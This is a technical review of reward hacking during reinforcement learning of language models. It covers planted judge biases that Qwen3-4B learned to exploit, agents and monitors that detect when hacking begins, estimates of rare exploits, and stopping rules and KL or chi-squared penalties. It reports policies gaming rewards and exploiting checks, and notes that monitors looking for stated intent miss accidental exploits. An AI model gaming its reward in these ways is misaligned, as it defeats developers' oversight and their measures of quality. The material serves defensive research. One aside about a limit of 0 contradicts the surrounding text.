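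proxy reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The clean score has faults of its own, but the researchers can see exactly how much reward the policy gains from the planted bias.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations. They did four runs on each dataset, each with a different planted bias: towards certain words, a fixed three-part format, a warm tone or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy did not learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench.

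To determine when hacking began, the researchers tracked the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the planted feature. They averaged both measures over five steps and defined the onset as the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried all twelve combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common result as the onset and reported the range across all twelve.

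| Planted bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Wording | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Wording | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy exploited the tone and wording biases first and self-praise last. The odds ratios in the table may explain this order. They compare how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. If 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, and the ratio is 0.44. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both, so training on good answers did not suppress it. Self-praise was more common in bad answers,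 so learning the task initially discouraged it. Six runs of one small model are not enough to prove this explanation, but the same pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Once hacking had begun, the share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the format run. Qwen3-4B found the required format difficult, producing it only 66% of the time when prompted directly, compared with 95–100% for the other features. The range for this run was 142 steps because the change was slow.

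### An agent that reads the training logs

The CHERRL researchers also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy rewards from each step, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about which feature the policy is exploiting, and measures how common that feature is at different steps. It then narrows the search to the steps where the feature started to spread. If the logs support none of its hypotheses, it raises no alarm.

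The comparison included Claude Code with four underlying models and a simpler monitor that read the reasoning and answers in three rollouts from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The errors below are averages over the runs in which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Error from onset (steps) | Distance outside range (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
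| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 45 | 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 46 | 37 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 70 | 55 | 0 of 6 |
| Reasoning monitor | 72 | 57 | 3 of 6 |
| Reasoning monitor with proxy scores | 100 | 85 | 3 of 6 |

RHDA did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus, so RHDA's tools and search procedure probably helped. Most of its remaining error came from the format run, where it chose step 383, 82 steps after the onset but still within the range. RHDA used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost around five cents.

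The agent had to compare steps to find when the hacking began. In a development run with another model, it looked mainly at the first and last steps. It recognised the hacking but put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116. A person reading the logs could easily make the same mistake, since hacking is most obvious at the end of a run.

RHDA located the onset of hacking in hindsight, using the complete log. The experiment didn't test whether an agent at step 91 of a live run could recognise the trick from its first weak traces. All six runs contained hacking, so the results also give no false-alarm rate for healthy runs. The agent sometimes found the right step but misidentified the trick. With Qwen3.5-397B, for example, it came within one step of the onset of self-praise on HealthBench but described the problem as a formatting template. A developer who relied on that description might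 have corrected the wrong part of the reward.

### Estimating the chance of an exploit while it is rare

All these detectors need some hacks to be present before they can find them. EleutherAI tried to measure a model's tendency to hack earlier, while exploits were still too rare to observe in ordinary sampling. It used *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects for having done so. The model receives the first few words of some reasoning that leads towards an exploit, and it writes the rest. The estimate is the average over all attempts of

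(1 if the exploit succeeds, otherwise 0) × p / q

where p is the probability that the model would have written those opening words itself, and q is their probability under the source that supplied them.

Suppose p is 0.00001 and q is 0.01 for every opening, so each successful exploit counts as p/q = 0.001. If 5 out of 100 attempts succeed, the estimated exploit rate is 5 × 0.001 / 100, or one in 20,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 20,000 rollouts to find one exploit.

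The method works well only if the opening words lead to exploits and resemble what the model would write. EleutherAI got such openings by fine-tuning a copy of the model on coding problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. The reasoning this copy then wrote tended towards exploits but kept much of the original model's style. Five-word openings from the copy led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts at the start of training, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude.

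EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b. It trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, rather than with reinforcement learning, because this was faster and more predictable. The table compares the method's estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling, on kinds of exploit the model had not seen in training.

| Training step | Estimated exploits per million rollouts | Measured exploits per million rollouts |
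|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 60 and 100,000 times too low. Going by the estimate at step 1, a million rollouts would almost certainly contain no exploits, but at the measured rate they would contain about 290. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low estimate that a run is safe. At step 76, the estimate was above one million per million, which is impossible for a rate. A few heavily weighted samples can distort the average this much.

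The early estimates were too low mainly because early exploits were mostly accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the reasoning that led to exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and by step 44 this had fallen to 16.7%. The supplied openings all pointed towards deliberate exploitation, so they missed the most common route to early exploits. A monitor that looks for stated intent would miss these exploits for the same reason.

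The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of exploit would exceed a 10% rate before training ended, using only how fast the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints. The AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. When the estimates used openings written by Claude, the AUCs were only 0.27 and 0.52.

However, the test had 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. The method mostly had to distinguish those models from one that had, which is much easier than predicting what will happen within a single reinforcement learning run. It also needs examples of an exploit to train the copy, so it may miss new kinds of exploits that don't resemble known ones.

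## Rules for stopping a run, and what they cost in final reward

A detector can warn a developer that a policy may be hacking, but the developer still has to decide when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. A checkpoint from too early misses some of the available improvement, and one from too late has lost improvement that the policy had already made. Developers can estimate both losses with Gao's law for reinforcement learning.

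### The cost of keeping the wrong checkpoint

Let x be a checkpoint's distance d from the reference policy (the square root of the KL divergence), divided by d*, the distance at which the gold reward peaks. Dividing the law by its peak value removes both α and β, which leaves

share of the peak gain = x(1 − ln x)

The same curve therefore applies to every proxy that the law fits. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, d is roughly proportional to the number of training steps, so x is also roughly the number of steps taken divided by the best number of steps.

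| KL divergence compared with the best | Training steps compared with the best | Share of the peak gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.5 | 15% |
| Half | 0.7 | 5% |
| Twice | 1.4 | 8% |
| Four times | 2 | 39% |
| 7.4 times | 2.7 | 100% |

If the gold reward peaks at step 500, any checkpoint between steps 300 and 730 keeps at least 90% of the gain. Outside that range, stopping too late loses more of the gain than stopping too early. A checkpoint from step 250 loses 15%, while one from step 1,000 loses 39%. When two checkpoints score about the same, the earlier one is therefore the safer choice.

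These losses depend on which checkpoint the developer keeps, not on when the run ends. If the policy was best at step 500 and the developer saved a copy then, training to step 1,000 wastes computing time, but the developer can still go back to that copy. The quality is lost only if nobody notices that the earlier copy was better, or if it no longer exists.

The percentages are only as reliable as the law, which Gao and colleagues fitted to a gold reward model's scores for small models. Because the law fails near d = 0, it probably understates how much reward is lost by stopping very early. Runs with an exploitable check can behave differently. In *ScalePRM*, accuracy collapsed suddenly, so a checkpoint slightly past the best one could have been almost useless.

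The calculation also treats the proxy as fixed, although a better proxy could raise the peak. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score rose throughout the run, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Adding penalties for newly discovered tricks during the run let them train for longer and get better final results than they would have by stopping at the original run's peak.

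### Choosing the stopping step in advance

The simplest rule is to end every run at a fixed step, perhaps the one that worked best last time. This needs no monitoring, but the right step varies even between runs with identical settings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that hacking emerged earlier in some runs than others, so the researchers trained every run long enough for hacking to take over completely if it was going to appear.

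*SimHack* shows roughly how much the onset of hacking varies between runs, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain a hack. The researchers ran each of eight training set-ups ten times, then used the median onset in five of the runs to predict the median in the other five. The average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11.3%. Single runs vary more than medians do, so a developer who stops a run at the predicted median will often be too late.

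Stopping at the 20th percentile of the predicted onsets is more cautious, since about four in five runs should reach that point before hacking becomes dominant. The simulator estimated this percentile only slightly better than the five real runs did, with an error score of 0.079 against 0.083. Half of the rollouts already contain hacks by the onset, so even this stopping point may be too late for a developer who wants a policy free of hacking.

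Stopping earlier may sacrifice little accuracy in this setting. The researchers used the simulator to order the training problems in ways that would delay hacking. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with ordinary orders, but accuracy just before the onset was only 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison is indirect, since the order of the problems can also affect accuracy. Still, it suggests that the policy had learned most of what it would learn long before the later onset.

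### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably ends optimisation before the true reward can fall. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, but no measurements of the true reward during the run.

The proof treats a policy as a point in space. Take an environment with a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid on which a policy moves from square to square. For each combination of state and action, such as "turn left on square 3", count how often the policy is expected to do it, giving later steps less weight. The list of these frequencies is the policy's *occupancy measure*, written η. The expected reward is then

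expected reward = Σ η(state, action) · R(state, action)

Expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure η, so each reward defines one direction in which return increases fastest. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because no policy can visit a square without first moving there or take an action a negative number of times.

Suppose optimisation starts inside this solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. At first it can move straight along the proxy's direction, and if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn and slide along it, where the proxy reward still rises, though more slowly. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward begins to fall.

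Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's own direction, so the proxy gain per unit of distance can only stay the same or shrink. Karwowski and colleagues use this gain as the warning signal. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. If the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward is at most φ + θ from the path. It can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first update for which

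proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · ‖MR‖

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures. ‖MR‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing the part that is the same for every policy, and it equals the largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance.

With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so optimisation should stop when the proxy gain drops below half of its maximum rate. Suppose ‖MR‖ is 2, which makes the threshold 1.0, and a run would make these three updates (the numbers are invented):

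| Update | Distance moved | Proxy gain | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The developer keeps the policy from after update 2. Update 3 would move at about 66° to the proxy's direction. If the true reward is 30° from the proxy on the side away from the update, the update moves at 96° to the true reward and lowers it by 0.04, assuming the two rewards have the same length. If the true reward is 30° from the proxy on the near side, the same update raises it by 0.32. Stopping here avoids the possible loss but gives up a much larger possible gain.

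If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases during the run, the policy selected by the rule has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. If that ratio increases at some point, the rule may stop the run too soon, but it still prevents the true reward from falling. The guarantee fails if θ is too small, and in the worst case the true reward then falls as far as it would have without the rule.

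### What the guarantee cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with an exact method instead of training a neural network, and increased the strength of optimisation in stages. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, but it never fell when they used the stopping rule.

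However, the rule also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The table gives the true reward lost by stopping under each of the two optimisation methods tested.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with one safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

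In about four-fifths of the experiments, the true reward was highest at the end of optimisation, so stopping early could not help. In a straight-line fit to the runs where the true reward fell, stopping broke even when the fall was about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. For smaller falls, stopping by the rule lost more reward than it saved on average, although individual results were widely scattered around the line. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule suits cases where avoiding a fall is essential, and they suggest using the same threshold to decide when to collect more information about the true reward.

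### Why a language model cannot use the rule directly

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers of 100 tokens alone give an occupancy measure of around 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from rollouts, but warn that this may take a lot of compute and be noisy. For long texts, two batches of rollouts from the same policy would share hardly any states after the first few tokens, so the occupancy measures estimated from them would look far apart even though the policy had not changed.

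A developer might replace the distance with the change in d, which is much easier to estimate. This loses the guarantee and would probably have failed in Gao's experiments, where the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. The gain per unit of d would have stayed about the same while the gold reward fell.

The angle θ is also hard to obtain. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating it from the amount and quality of the reward model's training data, or by having experts judge the true reward directly. But the angle depends on the rewards of all possible outputs, including gibberish that no labeller has compared, so a reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be at a large angle to the true reward. A cautious developer would then choose a large θ, and at 60° the rule already stops the run when the proxy reward rises at less than 87% of its maximum rate.

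### EvalStop

Developers of language models can more easily measure quality at intervals and stop when it declines. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, designed such a rule for cloud platforms, where many customers' training jobs share the same processors. It works as follows:

1. At each scheduled evaluation, compare the score with the previous one.
2. If the score is lower, add one to a counter. Otherwise set the counter back to zero.
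3. When the counter reaches k, end the job, free its processors and keep the checkpoint with the best score.

For reinforcement learning jobs, Zhang and colleagues set k, often called the *patience*, to 2. If the scores are 50, 56, 61, 60, 62, 59 and 57, the counter rises to 1 at 60 and returns to zero at 62. It reaches 2 at 57, so the job ends and the platform keeps the checkpoint that scored 62.

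Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated jobs, 80% of which were reinforcement learning runs. In 60% of these runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30 on the simulator's scale. In the other 40%, which were healthy, the score rose until the end apart from random noise. The platform evaluated each run after every 15% of its planned length. The table compares EvalStop with stopping at a fixed point and with stopping when the training loss levels off.

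| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point (50% or 65% of the run) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed rule stopped every reinforcement learning run, including the healthy ones. Its false-positive rate is only 64.5%, apparently because the calculation also counts other kinds of fine-tuning job, which the rule did not stop, as healthy cases. If all of EvalStop's false alarms were on reinforcement learning runs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy ones. The training loss was a poor indicator of hacking because the simulator made it level off at similar points in healthy and hacking runs.

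EvalStop reduced the share of computing time spent after a job's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. The saving is modest because EvalStop detects the decline late. If a run is evaluated at 60%, 75% and 90% of its length and peaks at 65%, it cannot show two genuine falls before the 90% evaluation. Evaluating every 5% of the run reduced the share of time spent after the peak to 17.6%.

All of these runs were simulated, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records. The simulation also made the task easier, because scores kept rising in healthy runs and clearly fell in hacking runs. Even so, when the standard deviation of the evaluation noise rose from 0.05 to 0.12, precision fell from 91.3% to 81.1% and recall from 88.9% to 69.6%. EvalStop was less affected by rarer hacking, and its precision was still 89.1% when only 20% of the reinforcement learning runs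 were hacking.

A real healthy run may level off long before it ends. Suppose quality stays constant and a developer takes six evaluations, each with independent noise. All 720 possible orderings of the six scores are then equally likely, and 371 of them contain two successive falls. EvalStop would therefore stop this run about half the time, although nothing had gone wrong. The risk grows quickly with the number of evaluations:

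| Evaluations on a flat curve | Chance of two successive falls | Chance of three successive falls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

Stopping on a permanent plateau does little harm, since all the checkpoints on it are about equally good. Stopping does more harm if the policy would have started improving again. Because EvalStop can also end a run on a plateau, an alarm is weak evidence of hacking. A developer should not change the reward on that evidence alone.

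EvalStop would probably have stopped the medical run by Yang and colleagues at some point during its slow decline, but mostly because of random falls in the score, since a slow decline looks much like a flat curve. The rule can also miss a clear decline if small rises interrupt it. For example, scores of 62, 58, 59, 55, 56 and 52 never fall twice in a row, so the counter never reaches 2.

### Stopping when MOP rises

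EvalStop needs a separate evaluation of quality. Miao and colleagues instead used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against a standard reward model. MOP is the share of answers that are outliers in the activations of their InfoRM reward model. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

On both of Miao and colleagues' test sets, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, the policy from the stopped run had a much higher win rate than the one from a full run with the same reward model. It also did better than a full run with a KL penalty. This comparison was reasonably fair to the KL penalty, because they had tuned its strength by hand, choosing from eight values between 0.0001 and 1.0. They explain the result by saying that a KL penalty restricts the policy throughout training, even while it is still improving, whereas stopping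 leaves it unrestricted until outliers appear.

The experiment covers only one small model from 2023, and Miao and colleagues do not say what value of MOP ended the run, so another developer would have to choose a threshold. The main difficulty is that MOP can also rise because of harmless changes and stay low during some hacks. Random variation is a smaller problem. In a sample of 500 answers with a true outlier share of 1%, MOP would usually vary by less than half a percentage point, so a threshold of 5% would almost never cause a false alarm by chance. Developers can calculate MOP at every step, so a safer use is to run a full evaluation when it rises and end the run only if quality has also fallen.

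### Choosing the interval, the patience and the checkpoint

If hacking develops gradually, a long interval between evaluations reduces final quality only slightly. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint after every 15% of its length and the gold reward peaks at 65%. Under Gao's law, the nearest checkpoint, at 60%, loses less than 1% of the gain. The main drawback of a long interval is the computing time spent before the developer notices the decline.

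Sudden exploits require shorter intervals between evaluations. In the earlier invented example, the exploit spread from 1% to half of the rollouts in 66 steps, so evaluating every 20 steps would give three or four measurements during that rise. Saving a checkpoint usually takes much less compute than evaluating it, so a developer who cannot run that many evaluations can save a checkpoint every 20 steps, evaluate every fifth one, and go back to the others if the score drops.

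Patience should be higher when evaluations are more frequent, unless the rule ignores small falls. In the EvalStop simulations, the platform stopped an average of 93 of the 200 jobs in each simulation with a patience of 2, but only two with a patience of 4. Because evaluations came every 15% of the run, there was seldom time for four falls after the peak. With twenty evaluations, a patience of 2 would stop nearly every run that levelled off.

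How large a fall in score must be to be meaningful depends on the noise. Lambert quotes a standard deviation of 1.48 points for GPQA, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a fall of five points probably reflects a real change. The developer can also compare non-overlapping averages of three successive scores, which reduces the noise in the difference by about 40% but delays detection.

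*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends a rule that measures patience in training steps. The developer tracks how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those the model gave before reinforcement learning. If the reward model's score keeps rising but this win rate has not improved for 200 steps, the developer stops the run and returns to the last checkpoint without signs of hacking. Unlike EvalStop, this rule does not wait for quality to fall, so it can end a run on a plateau before any harm is done. The 200-step figure is a rule of thumb and would not suit every run. The two *ScalePRM* policies that failed within 100 steps, for example, would have collapsed long before the rule could stop them.

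Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score introduces another error. If six checkpoints are equally good and the evaluation has a standard deviation of 1.48 points, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The choice does no harm in this case, but the developer will overestimate the policy. If the checkpoints differ in quality, noise can lead the developer to choose a worse one. A developer can reduce both problems by re-evaluating the top two or three checkpoints on new prompts and using only the new scores to choose between them.

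The overestimate grows if the developer uses the same evaluation for many decisions. If ten runs with twenty checkpoints each produced 200 equally good candidates, the highest score would be about four points too high. The developer may also keep reward settings that happened to do well on those prompts. The developer should therefore use one set of prompts to decide when to stop and a separate set to measure the final policy, and should use the measurement set only once.

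Testing on new prompts does not help if the scoring method is biased. A stopping rule based on HealthBench would not have ended the run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger grader, but HealthBench probably shared the training reward's bias. The final evaluation should therefore use both new prompts and a different scoring method.

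## KL penalties compared with stopping early

Stopping early works only if the developer notices in time that the policy has drifted too far from the reference policy. A KL penalty doesn't depend on this, because it discourages that drift at every step. But the developer has to choose the penalty's strength before the run starts, and so has to judge in advance how much drift will be useful.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

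With a KL penalty, training maximises

expected proxy reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective comes from optimal control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues brought it to language models in 2019. If β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward, and nothing in it keeps the policy close to the original model.

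For any positive β, the best possible policy reweights the reference policy:

optimal probability of y = reference probability of y · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward of output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(policy ‖ optimal policy)

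The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals the optimal one.

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit in one answer out of 1,000, and the exploit scores 10 points more than a normal answer. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(10/β):

| β | Share of answers using the exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
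|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 44% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 96% | 6.4 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 turns an occasional exploit into the policy's normal behaviour. The KL divergence is only 6.4 nats, far less than PPO runs often reach, so a policy can have a low divergence and still exploit the reward.

A policy that always uses an exploit with reference probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p). The divergence is 6.9 nats for an exploit that appears once in 1,000 answers and 13.8 nats for one that appears once in a million, so the penalty only doubles for an exploit that is a thousand times rarer.

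The coefficients used in reasoning training are much smaller than those in the table. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, so a reward of 1 offsets a divergence of 25 nats. If an exploit scores 1 and all other answers score 0, the optimal policy would use the exploit in at least half of its answers, even if the reference policy used it only once in 70 billion. Rahman and colleagues used a β of 0.001, which raises the figure to 1,000 nats, so it is not surprising that the penalty failed to save their runs.

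A small penalty can still keep an exploit rare when honest answers earn the same reward. The formula then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and exploits the check 0.01% of the time, the optimal policy uses the exploit in at most about 0.1% of answers, however small β is. Without a penalty, every mixture of the two is equally good, and which one the policy learns depends on the course of training. On problems that the reference policy almost never solves honestly, a small penalty does not keep the exploit rare.

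### Gao's experiment

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths on a 1.2B policy, using a proxy reward model of the same size. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier in the run, but at any given KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping".

At the same KL divergence, the proxy reward was higher with a penalty than without one, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. This is plausibly because a penalty removes drift that does not raise the proxy reward, so more of the divergence comes from changes that do. In this experiment, those changes brought no extra gold reward.

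Gao and colleagues report some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Their runs without a KL penalty were also still partly constrained, because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit made the divergence from the reference policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

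### When a penalty and a stop are equivalent

In an idealised run, the two methods give exactly the same policies. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every output by exp(c · r), where c is a small constant, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After k steps, the probability of each output is proportional to

reference probability · exp(k · c · r)

This is the penalised optimum for β = 1/(kc). Stopping after k steps therefore gives the same policy as training to the end with that β. If c is 0.01, the policy in the earlier example uses the exploit in 13% of its answers at step 50 and in 96% at step 100.

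Real training differs from this because the policy learns only from sampled rollouts, so an exploit that never appears in a rollout earns no reward. The outputs also share network weights, so an update that raises the probability of one output changes the probabilities of others. A KL penalty and early stopping can still be equivalent in practice if the true reward depends only on the KL divergence and not on how the policy got there. The penalised run must also last long enough to settle, and the developer must choose a β that makes it settle near the peak of the true reward.

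The final KL divergence is sensitive to β. If the proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, the penalised objective is ad − βd², where a is a constant. This is greatest at d = a/(2β), so the final KL divergence is proportional to 1/β², and halving β quadruples it. Under Gao's law for reinforcement learning, overshooting the best KL divergence by a factor of four loses more gold reward than undershooting it by the same factor, so a penalty that is somewhat too strong is safer than one that is too weak.

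A developer can also adjust β during the run to hold the KL divergence near a target. The developer then doesn't have to guess β but still has to choose a sensible target, which depends partly on the amount of comparison data.

Stopping early lets the developer choose from a range of divergences using saved checkpoints from one run, whereas testing a different β takes another run. However, a policy in an unpenalised run can change a great deal between evaluations, and the developer needs a reliable signal to recognise the best checkpoint. A penalty works even against undetected exploits, but it also holds back useful changes. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the penalty reduced both code gaming and helpfulness.

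Experiments that combine the two methods suggest they are not always interchangeable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run. The table gives the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

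| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Adding a KL penalty made a difference of four to nine points, when we would expect little difference if it did the same job as early stopping. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned its strength at each model size and the unpenalised runs had no such setting to tune. But this probably does not explain gaps that large. Another possible reason for them is the training algorithm, since an explicit penalty may matter more when nothing else limits how quickly the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had no effect, whereas Gao's PPO runs limited each update.

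Miao and colleagues found the opposite with Llama2-7B. The run they stopped using MOP did better than a full run with a KL penalty. The two experiments used different models, algorithms and stopping signals, so neither shows that one method is better in general. A developer can also use both by stopping a penalised run if its quality falls.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The penalised optimum exists only if Z is finite. Z is infinite when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

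Suppose a proxy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Only one answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces answers scoring above 100,000, but only 0.01% of the time, gains at least as much with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. Raising the threshold further, and producing such answers less often, can make the divergence arbitrarily small while preserving the gain. So for any penalty coefficient β, some policy of this kind gains more proxy reward than the KL penalty subtracts.

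Nearly all of this policy's answers are the same as the reference policy's. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, the few unusual answers cannot raise its average by much, so the policy is practically no better than the reference policy. The theorem holds even if the errors depend on quality, but it does not show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

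A bounded reward, such as a test score between 0 and 1, rules out this failure. Developers can cap other rewards, but a cap can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that, with capped rewards, has no reason to take very large gains and losses into account.

They also prove that the expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. The proof also assumes that proxy scores have a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, a weaker penalty is eventually always better, and the penalty's only possible benefit is to keep training stable.

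Independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact except for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Among outputs with a proxy score of at least 1, the average true reward is 0.74. With a minimum score of 4, it is only 0.32, because most of the selected outputs are mediocre ones with large errors. With much stricter thresholds, the average rises slowly towards 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0) rather than growing without bound.

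The two theorems therefore do not cover the case where a KL penalty is probably most useful, which is when errors are light-tailed but grow as the policy moves away from familiar outputs. A reward model that always prefers longer answers makes errors of this kind.

### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that still holds when the errors depend on quality. They assume that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the outputs of the reference policy. They then replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

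χ² = average over the policy's outputs of (policy probability / reference probability) − 1

and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward across that policy's outputs. The policy must not produce any output that has zero probability under the reference policy. Language models normally meet this condition because they give every token some probability.

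The best-of-n policies make it possible to calculate how far the guarantee reaches. Their chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if no scores tie. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the results are:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 2.07 | None |

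The guarantee is very conservative because it covers the worst case, in which the proxy is wrong about exactly the outputs that the policy favours. If the true reward were also normally distributed, best-of-32 would improve it by 1.66 standard deviations.

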